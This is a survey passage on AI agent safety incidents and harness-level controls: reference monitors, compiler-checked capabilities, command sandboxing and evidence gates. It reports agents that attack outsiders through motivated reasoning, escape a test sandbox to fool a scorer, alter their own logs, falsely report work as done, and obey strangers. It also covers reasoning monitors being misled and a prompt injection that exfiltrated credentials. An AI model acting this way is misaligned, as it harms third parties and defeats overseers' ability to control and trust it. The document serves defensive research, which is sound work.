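AISI's researchers then tested how much the choice of model matters. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Each agent had a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

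| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
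| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Every model was tested on the same scenarios, but the rate of attempted harm ranged from 0% to 60% across models, so this failure, unlike the session-start theft, is one the model can prevent.

The low rates are harder to interpret than the high ones. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly stopped because of obstacles, so it might have gone further in an easier setting. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs. Mythos 5 suspected that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the newer Anthropic models often did, so their better results could come from better judgement or from recognising the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the tool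 results were fabricated.

Missing information does not explain Mythos 5's behaviour. The researchers took the compacted history from just before the original attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even though, when asked directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person.

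When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs (12%). This result supports both sides. An explicit rule in the context, which the harness can preserve, made a very large difference, but the model still sometimes broke the rule while it was in the context.

Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad inferences. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because every invalid inference they found favoured continuing the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they lacked access to the training data that could confirm this.

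Such reasoning also weakens one kind of safeguard outside the model, monitors that read the model's reasoning for signs of bad intent. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable. In AISI's case, the alarm came from ordinary monitoring of network traffic, which did not depend on what the model wrote about its reasons.

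### An agent that followed a stranger's wishes

*Agents of Chaos* looked for failures of judgement in agents with wide permissions. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six OpenClaw agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, with email, chat and the ability to run commands. The study documents eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands or reported unfinished work as complete.

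In the first case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash later revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After the researcher pressed further, it offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option, and asked for confirmation. The researcher confirmed twice. Ash ran the reset and lost access to its mail, but did not properly check that the password was gone.

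A harness could have reduced this risk by accepting destructive requests only from the owner, or by providing a tool that deletes one message. But an identity check would not block a small request from the owner, which can also lead an agent to a drastic solution. Ash asked for confirmation from the person who wanted the deletion, not from the owner, who stood to lose the mailbox. Recognizing that the solution was out of proportion to the problem required judgement about what the owner would want.

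In a less dramatic failure, an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered. Every reply used the same permission, so a permission check would have passed them all. The researchers eventually fixed the problem with a simple rule that restricted replies to unread messages, but they learned which rule to write only after watching the agent fail for several days.

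The study shows that these failures happen but not how often. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted command-line access and let several people command them, against OpenClaw's security advice. They also deliberately looked for weaknesses and did not try to estimate rates.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most disputed incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates advanced models, treats the event as a misalignment incident, while others regard it mainly as an engineering failure.

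The evidence for misalignment is what the agents did with the access they found. Nobody told them to attack another company, and many recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating for a higher score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Some agents saw the same messages and refused to take part, which shows that each agent's outcome depended partly on how its model responded.

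The behaviour also appears in models other than the unreleased one that drove the attack. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, reproduced the misaligned behaviours with publicly available models in a simulation of the original setting. An automated auditor given only a general description and enough computing power could elicit similar behaviours. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced only the first step, in which agents that cannot finish a task ask for help through a channel that nobody assigned to them.

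Critics who blame the engineering point to the missing safeguards. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) quotes the security expert Dan Guido, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick adds that describing the models as unstoppable flatters the company that built them and steers lawmakers towards the wrong remedies. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, the former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident entirely. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, the engineer Haldar objects that agents could alter records of their own actions, which ordinary security practice would have prevented.

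OpenAI's own account supports much of this criticism. The company had not applied its usual protections to the test or run its monitors of model reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who later had to respond. Hugging Face also missed a chance to react sooner because, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), its security software connected the early signals but did not rate them as urgent or call the team on duty.

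Khlaaf's claim that basic practices would have been enough is harder to support, because OpenAI had tested the isolation before the incident and the agents still got around it. Better monitoring would probably have limited the damage, but it may not have prevented it entirely.

OpenAI also reports that using the harness and system prompt from its public product can make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. A system prompt works by changing what the model reads, so it protects only if the model acts on it, and the figure doesn't separate the prompt's effect from that of the rest of the harness. The lower rate is also still above zero, and with tens of thousands of agents running at once, one success can spread to the others.

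METR's findings don't settle the dispute either. METR had evidence about why agents joined the attack but did not assess how easily better engineering would have stopped them. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the investigation's scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

By the same test as the five failures in the table, changes to either the models or the safeguards around them could have prevented the intrusion. Models that stopped when a task proved impossible would not have attacked anyone, and better monitoring could have halted the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The two readings differ more about which remedy will last. In an interview reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Sabin, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra called relying only on secure test environments a "losing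 battle", arguing that agents with the same motives will soon be much more capable. Her argument is plausible, but it is a forecast about how quickly attack and defence will improve, which one incident cannot confirm.

Fixing the problem in training would also require a clearer understanding of the agents' motive, and *Deviant Machines* reports differing accounts of it. Hugging Face's investigators inferred that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR stressed their interest in the scorer. OpenAI found that most of them already had a correct answer but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Removing the published solutions would address the first motive but do little about the other two.

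METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. Answering the same questions for a larger set of incidents would supply the half of the coding that Ng and colleagues left out. METR expects a full investigation of one incident to take weeks or months.

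## Guarantees that have to be built outside the model

A guarantee is a property that holds whatever the model outputs, as long as certain other components work as assumed. The table lists five failures, the property that would stop each one, and the component that has to provide that property.

| Failure | Property that would stop it | Component that must provide it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plugin update adds a hook that steals access keys | The harness runs only code that someone has authorised | The part of the harness that loads extensions | Approval of each hook |
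| A relay replaces the model's tool call | The harness acts only on the call that the provider sent | The model's provider, with a checking program beside the harness | Signed responses |
| Compaction drops a rule the user gave | Every standing rule reaches the model word for word | The part of the harness that builds the context | Rule pinning |
| A retry repeats a payment | Each intended action takes effect at most once | The outside service, with a label that the harness keeps | Idempotency keys |
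| A stranger gains the agent's permissions through an unchecked route | Every request passes one check of who sent it and what it would do | The harness's access control | A single shared check |

Harness developers can't provide all of this alone, because the provider has to sign its responses and the outside service has to honour the keys. Rule pinning guarantees less than the other remedies, since the model must still obey the rule it reads. The shared access check matters most, because the others depend on it. Approving hooks and pinning rules give no protection if an attacker can edit the list of approved hooks or the stored rules by some other route.

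### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked out what such a check requires long before AI agents existed. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, including some who could write and run their own programs, to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for stopping a malicious user from taking over such a machine. The panel assumed that a user's program might attempt anything, so the protection had to work no matter what the program was written to do. The same assumption is appropriate when designing protection against a misaligned or misled model.

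The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. A working version has to meet three requirements:

1. The system must always invoke it.
2. Nobody may be able to tamper with it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system, as an example of a real system that fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check when the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

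OpenClaw failed the first two requirements because it had no single check and anyone with a gateway token could edit the list of approved commands. A second model that reviews tool calls could meet those two but not the third, because nobody can test a language model completely, so it can reduce harm but cannot guarantee anything.

Attack tests can't supply the guarantee either. Anderson reported that every known "tiger team", a group hired to break into a system, had succeeded. Even if one had failed, that wouldn't have shown the system was secure, because a team can only reveal the flaws it finds. Likewise, a harness that blocks every attack in a benchmark may still have flaws that those attacks don't exploit.

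*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes eight design principles, one of which, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Several agent failures occur at these times. The malicious hook arrives in an update and runs at start-up, and the restored agent repeats its payment during recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against reusing the result of an old check, because the permission may have changed since. A harness does this when it lets a new hook inherit the approval the user gave an earlier version of the plugin.

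"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" recommends least privilege partly because it reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit. If a hook that formats code has no network access, nobody needs to search it for ways to send out keys. The paper also recommends listing what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something useful, so users soon notice it, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, and normal use may never reveal it. OpenClaw's developers learned this when their list of protected settings fell out of date.

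### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor can't enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can't foresee what the program will do next or compare this run with other possible runs, and it has to act after a finite number of steps.

Schneider proved that these limits leave only what computer scientists call safety properties. Let *P* be the set of acceptable runs. *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ outside it, there is a step *i* after which no continuation τ can make the run acceptable:

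σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*.

In other words, every violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair it. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops the program.

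A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, much as Ramadge and Wonham did for controllers.

The next table applies the theory to agents. The spending limit and the rules on revoked access, confirmations and personal data are based on Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026). The rule about checking a report is the kind of rule that *VIGIL* (2026) enforces for agent skills.

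| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it exactly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never write to the production database | Yes | It can block the write |
| Never pay one recipient more than €500 a day | Yes, given a trusted clock | It can keep a running total |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Yes | It can remember the revocation |
| Release no report before the required check | Yes | It can look for the check in its record |
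| Confirm every payment eventually | No | A missing confirmation could still arrive |
| Never email personal data to outsiders | Only if something can reliably recognise personal data | Recognising it requires judgement |
| Serve the user's real interest | No | No program can reliably recognise a violation |

A monitor can't enforce a rule like "serve the user's real interest", partly because the rule requires the agent to do something useful and a monitor can only block actions. A company can replace the rule with ones that a monitor can check, such as a cap on refunds, but these only limit the damage from the agent's bad judgement.

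Ray measured how many ordinary instructions have to be blocked to enforce rules that depend on meaning. In one test, 23 models judged 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. To certify that a judge would miss no more than 5% of the malicious instructions, Ray's method had to block every instruction, whichever judge it used. With a 10% limit and Gemma-2-9B as the judge, it still had to block 78% of the ordinary instructions. The small sample partly explains these results, because 35 malicious instructions are too few to certify a very low miss rate. But the judges were also easy to mislead. A 16-token note falsely claiming an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested.

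In a live test of 949 episodes, a small reviewing model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. It also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

### Rules about more than one run

Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a meeting and lets it tell others when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. One Tuesday the user has an ordinary meeting at ten, and the assistant offers two o'clock. If the ten o'clock entry had been a confidential job interview, the assistant would have offered four o'clock, although the same times were free. Either offer is acceptable by itself, but the choice between them leaks information because it depends on why the user is busy.

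*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. Each run on its own could have come from an honest assistant, so flagging it would risk a false alarm. When nine language models reviewed the individual actions in an example, they approved them almost every time, but they flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. The paper also surveys six guardrail systems, none of which compares runs.

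Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of violation tested, but the paper attributes this to the model's good behaviour, not to a monitor. The harness could provide a guarantee by giving the model only the user's free and busy times. The model's choice then couldn't depend on why the user was busy. But the model also couldn't use those reasons to help the user, for example by working out which appointment would be easiest to move.

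### Code that a compiler checks first

Unlike a monitor, a compiler analyses a program before it runs and can rule out whole classes of behaviour on every possible run. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to control agents. In its system, TACIT, the model writes a short Scala 3 program instead of requesting tools one by one. The compiler rejects any program that could exceed its permissions, and only accepted programs run.

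The permissions are capabilities. A capability is a value in the program, such as an open file, that gives the program access to something. The program can't create capabilities, so it has only those the harness grants. The compiler also records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function that uses none is called pure and can't write to a file or send a message.

TACIT wraps secret text in a container that the agent's program can't open. The program can ask the container to apply a function to the text, but the function must be pure and the result stays wrapped. In simplified form:

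```
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(s => s.length)              // accepted
secret.map(s => { file.write(s); s })  // rejected
```

The function in the second line only counts characters. The one in the third line would copy the secret into an ordinary file. That function's type shows that it uses the capability `file`, so the compiler rejects the program before anything runs.

Some capabilities also expire. A program can get access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access afterwards. If the program prints a secret, the user sees the text on screen, but the model receives only asterisks. A separate trusted model can summarise secret documents, and its summaries stay wrapped too.

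Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak secrets from a software project. They ran 120 trials with planted malicious instructions and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets or tried to trick the agent into revealing them. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked any secrets that were wrapped. Without the wrapping, Sonnet leaked secrets in two of the 131 trials and MiniMax in 11. An agent with a true leak rate of about 2% could still show zero leaks in 131 trials, so the case for TACIT depends mainly on the compiler's rules. In a broader test of planted instructions in areas such as banking and travel, TACIT blocked all but one attack.

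Writing programs in this restricted language did not make the agents noticeably worse at their work. The table shows the share of tasks they completed on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop.

| Model | Airline, ordinary tools | Airline, TACIT | Shop, ordinary tools | Shop, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
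| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Odersky and colleagues attribute the small gains to clearer tool descriptions and the compiler's error messages. Fewer than 8% of the programs needed a second attempt in any of these settings. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. The difference is five problems, which could easily be due to chance.

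The guarantee has gaps. A program could still leak a little information through how long it takes to run. If the program runs an outside command, the compiler can't check what that command does. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox. Computer-checked proofs cover the basic type system, but there is not yet a proof that the restricted language as a whole provides the promised protection.

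### Watching what a command does

The gap around outside commands matters most for coding agents, which do much of their work through the shell. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) is a reference monitor for this case. It runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records what the command actually does and checks this against the rules. If the command passes, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

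Tether also tracks where sensitive data goes. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then tries to upload the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because copying the inventory into the file marked it as sensitive.

To do this, Tether assumes that anything a program writes may contain anything it has read. This is stricter than necessary and causes some false alarms, as Schneider's theory predicts for any monitor that tries to control the flow of information. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs and stopped all the attacks that Sistla and colleagues counted as within its scope. They excluded attacks that went through databases or background programs, which Tether can only block entirely, and attacks that broke no rule about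 data flow, such as a harmful change that looks like ordinary work.

### Evidence before a task counts as done

A monitor can block forbidden actions, but it can't make an agent do what the user asked. It can still stop the harness from accepting a task as complete without evidence. For example, a monitor can't enforce "finish the patch", but it can enforce "never accept a patch before its tests have passed", because that is a safety property. Ng and colleagues propose this kind of gate as the second half of their case for safety in the harness.

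The gate uses a record of everything the agent does. Each event *i* has a type *k*ᵢ (such as a file change or a test run), a time *t*ᵢ, contents *p*ᵢ and a hash

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*k*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Each hash depends on the one before, so changing an old event changes every hash after it. This reveals tampering only if a recent hash is stored where the agent can't reach it, because an attacker who could rewrite the whole record could also recalculate every hash.

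Ng and colleagues distinguish hard evidence from soft evidence. Evidence is hard if an ordinary program can check it against something outside the model, for example by running the tests again or looking up a legal citation. The model's statement that the tests passed is soft evidence, and so is its written reasoning, because believing either one means trusting the model. For a task with a set of requirements *R*, the rule is

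accept ⇔ for every *r* in *R*, the record contains an event that passes a hard check for *r*.

For a software patch, the harness requires four events: the change to the file, a run of the developer's tests, the result of that run, and a saved version of the code that links the change to the result. If the model reports success without running the tests, the harness rejects the work.

Researchers reviewed 32 cases in which an AI system had wrongly reported success and judged what evidence would have exposed each error. A citation lookup would have been enough in eight cases, captured logs in eight and a test run in seven. Five would have needed a person's approval, three a check of an outside system and one a screenshot. Of the 12 agent systems they examined, only GitHub Copilot's coding agent and the OSWorld benchmark documented a gate requiring such evidence. The findings about the 32 cases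 are judgements made in hindsight, not results from testing a gate on working agents.

The gate's decisions depend on the quality of its checks. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable tests produce wrong decisions, and they cite a study in which 7.8% of apparently correct patches failed when researchers ran the developers' full set of tests. They go too far in writing that an agent "cannot produce a valid test re-run" for a patch that steals data, because a patch can fix the bug, pass every test and also steal data. The gate would also have accepted the altered Django patch from Luo and colleagues' relay experiments.

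The gate also acts too late to prevent some harm. It could have rejected the Replit agent's false report, but the database would already have been gone.

### What each guarantee depends on

Every guarantee depends on the components in its trusted computing base. For TACIT, these are the Scala compiler, the library that grants capabilities, the software that runs the program and, if the agent uses one, the trusted model. For Tether, they include the operating system kernel, the software that traces commands, the network proxy, and the code that works out what each command did. A flaw in any of these can break the guarantee, however well the model behaves. They are ordinary software and can contain the same kinds of mistakes as OpenClaw's gateway.

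Anderson proposed keeping the trusted part small. TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines, which a careful team can review. But the compiler and operating system it relies on are far larger, and Anderson had already considered 200,000 instructions too many to verify. A small library still has an advantage over a large harness, because many people use and test the same compiler and operating system, while each harness has its own access checks.

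The rule itself can also be wrong. Schneider noted that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition covers every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Similarly, a rule against writing to production has to cover more than direct commands, because an agent might also reach the production database through a deployment tool or a script scheduled for later. If the rule covers only the command, the agent can still destroy the data even when the monitor enforces the rule perfectly.

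Software can find some of these mistakes. Tether's rules are written in Lean, so their designers can prove, for example, that no sequence of permitted actions reads a sensitive file and then uses the network. Someone still has to decide what to prove and which files are sensitive. Ray also shows that the language for writing rules must not be too powerful. If it allows two counters that can go both up and down, no program can decide in general whether a rule will ever block anything. A language whose counters only go up avoids this problem and can still express spending limits and revoked access.

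More detailed rules can create new openings for attackers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such rules may depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write. For example, if an agent may pay only accounts that appear on an invoice it has read, an attacker could get paid by sending it an invoice.

Finally, a guarantee may depend on an assumption the harness can't check. TACIT treats its summarising model as pure, which assumes that the service behind it doesn't keep the documents for later requests. The compiler can check that the agent's program gives the service no capabilities, but it can't check what the service does with the text.

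### When AI writes the trusted code

These guarantees cover the model working inside the harness, but not a model that wrote the harness. If that model left a flaw in the access check, by mistake or on purpose, the flaw is part of the trusted computing base.

Anderson's panel had the same concern about human programmers. Anyone who helped build or maintain the operating system could leave a "trap door", a hidden way around the controls. The panel therefore wanted people with full security clearance to write the security code in a controlled environment. Developers have no equally established way to clear a model. A model that behaves well in every test could still write code with a subtle flaw.

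Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents can help write the typed tool descriptions that TACIT relies on, with people reviewing them before use. A mistake in a description can undo the protection without causing a compiler error. For example, if the description of a payroll tool returns salaries as ordinary text instead of wrapping them as secret, the compiler will let the agent's program send them to an untrusted model. TACIT also lets programmers exempt parts of the library from its restrictions if they take responsibility for showing that the code is harmless. A model that can grant such exemptions without review has to be trusted as much as the compiler.

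Proofs let people use code without trusting its author. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a given rule. A small checker verifies the proof before the program runs. If the checker is correct, it will reject any program that breaks the rule, even if the author is careless or malicious. An AI could write both the program and the proof, and people would need to trust only the checker, the rule and the system description that the proof uses.

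The rule then needs the most human attention. A proof that no file labelled sensitive leaves the machine does not protect payroll files that the model failed to label. Labels and rules are usually much shorter than the code that enforces them, so people can review them more thoroughly. Reviewers still have to work out what the rule omits, which is harder than confirming that it looks reasonable.

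Where there are no proofs, another model can review the code, as Claude Code and Codex did for Xie and colleagues' relay. Both caught most or all of the planted violations. But two copies of the same model might overlook the same flaws, and this result doesn't show how often one would miss flaws the other introduced. Using a different model or a human reviewer reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

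If an agent can install changes to its own monitor, the monitor doesn't meet the requirement to be tamper-proof, even if every change so far has been an improvement. The agent can still propose changes, as long as a separate process that it can't alter checks and installs them.

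## How research agendas divide the work

Few researchers dispute that safe agents need both good training and controls outside the model. They disagree about which kind of work the field has neglected and who should do it.

### Putting the system first

Ng and colleagues want the harness to enforce safety partly because trained behaviour and written rules fail in different ways. Training optimises a learned substitute for what people prefer, and a model can exploit the gap between the two without anyone noticing. When an agent gets round a written rule, they argue, people can observe the violation and repair the rule within hours. They exaggerate the contrast, because written rules can also fail unnoticed, as OpenClaw's list of protected settings did when it fell out of date.

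Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that safety training for agents has aimed at the wrong object. A harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn from labelled examples to withhold it. Deleting an account is harmful only if it goes beyond what the user authorised. If auth(*a*) is the authority that action *a* uses and *A* is the authority the user granted, a safe action must satisfy

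auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*.

According to Li and Zhao, *A* is absent from the text the model reads, so training a model to refuse can teach it only surface signs of danger, such as suspicious words. In one study they review, models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. A trained model also carried out 78% of a set of attacks that avoided suspicious words. The original model refused one of these attacks, a request to delete a user's account as part of a supposed test.

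Leaving out the training did not solve the problem. In another of the studies, leading models used only the authority the task required in fewer than 15% of requests. Li and Zhao therefore want an external check on every action. They also want safety tests to report separately whether the agent did the task, stayed within its authority and resisted outside control. If a test scores only refusals, an agent that opens one folder gets the same score as one that opens the whole account.

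Li and Zhao's example undermines their stronger claim, that no training on inputs and outputs can make actions safe. The original model refused the deletion although it had no more information about *A* than the trained one, so models can infer something about authority from context. The studies show that one kind of training damages this ability. A harness can also state the grant in the context. Li and Zhao list how to specify *A* for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem, and their external check can't work without that specification.

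### What nobody can verify in general

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) questions alignment as a goal. He argues that it has no fixed target because people's values conflict and change. Even if the target were fixed, no general method could guarantee that a model would meet it in open-ended use. And agents that each meet the target can still do harm together. In one experiment he cites, organisations of several agents reached business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

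The claim about guarantees rests partly on proofs about how hard it is to check a system.

| What someone wants to check | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A non-trivial property of any general program | Undecidable: no method gives the right answer for every program |
| A simple property of a ReLU network, a common type of neural network | NP-complete: every known method can take exponentially long |
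| A simple property of an idealised transformer, the design behind language models | EXPSPACE-complete: the memory required can grow exponentially |
| Whether an action by a sufficiently expressive system will cause harm | Undecidable |

The first row follows from a standard argument. If a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever deletes a file, we could use it to find out whether any harmless computation finishes, by adding a deletion at the end and running the checker on the result. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case, so no such checker can exist.

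Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results. They rule out a checker that works for every system, but a particular system may still be easy to check. The undecidability results also assume unlimited memory, which a model on its own doesn't have. A model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, so checking them all is possible in principle but not in practice.

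The same limits apply to the harness, because it is also a program. Engineers can avoid them by writing code in a form that is easy to check and rejecting anything else, as TACIT's compiler does. Nobody knows how to train a capable language model in such a form. The proofs are therefore a reason to prefer system-level guarantees only where engineers keep the trusted code simple.

Tests can miss rare failures. A model that passes 10,000 tests without an error could still fail in about 0.03% of runs, or 300 times in a million, even if the tests resemble real use. Großmann also warns that rare failures add up at scale, though he still regards alignment as an important way to reduce risk.

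### How the developers divide it

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to technical AI safety includes separate defences for the model and for the system around it. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite it as an example of defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety doesn't depend on all of them working.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) similarly assigns alignment to make harmful actions less likely, monitoring to detect them, and security measures to limit what a model can reach. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the priority changes with the stage of development, from sandboxes during research, to alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, to protection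 against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in a March submission to NIST, the US standards agency, that agent security "is a property of the whole system, not just the model". It lists four layers (the model, its tools, the harness and the environment where the agent runs) and says that controls at one layer can't replace those at another. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) assigns the model the task of recognising when to stop and ask, which the other layers can't do well. Anthropic trains for this by placing Claude in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing. Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

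Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also puts work on containment before work on the model's behaviour. An internal exercise shows why. A researcher sent an employee a phishing email containing a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Claude had little reason to suspect the instruction because it came from the user. Limits on the network and the file system would have stopped the theft whatever Claude decided.

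### The case for alignment first

The opposing argument starts from the possibility that the agent itself looks for a way around its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model told to post its results only on the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to publish on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. When its sandbox blocked the upload, the model searched for about an hour, found a vulnerability and published the result. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

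Persistence matters because many small chances add up. If each attempt has an independent probability ε of finding a hole, then *n* attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability ε = 1/1,000, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 1% of the time, and at least one of 5,000 succeeds more than 99% of the time. Better engineering lowers ε, but more capable agents raise it again and can make more attempts. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that METR's Ajeya Cotra expects securing test environments alone to fail for this reason, and that she wants shared minimum standards so that models no longer have a motive to cheat.

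Also, no list of rules covers open-ended work. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. Neither agent exceeds its permissions, and nobody thought to forbid what they did.

Ng and colleagues reply that the harness needs to control only an agent's effects, and that when no checkable standard exists, a person can approve any action that isn't safe to repeat. This relies heavily on approval, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often users approve a harmful one. Still, a person who has to approve hundreds of actions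 is a poor substitute for an agent with good judgement.

The case for working on alignment first is therefore strong when an agent might search for holes or has to interpret a vague request. It is weak for failures like the session-start hook and the delayed payment, which good motives can't prevent.

### A count of 28,560 papers

Ng and colleagues argue that the field has neglected the system, and they counted papers to support this view. They searched the titles of all 28,560 papers accepted from 2023 to 2025 by three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Among the titles they tagged as alignment work, about 58% to 64% concerned training and 5% to 8% concerned safeguards for deployed systems. They report 8 to 12 times as much training-time as deployment-time work. There was more training-time work at every conference in every year, though the size of the gap varied.

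These are estimates, because some conference listings loaded incompletely and Ng and colleagues had to correct for the missing part. A title also may not show whether a method works during training or afterwards.

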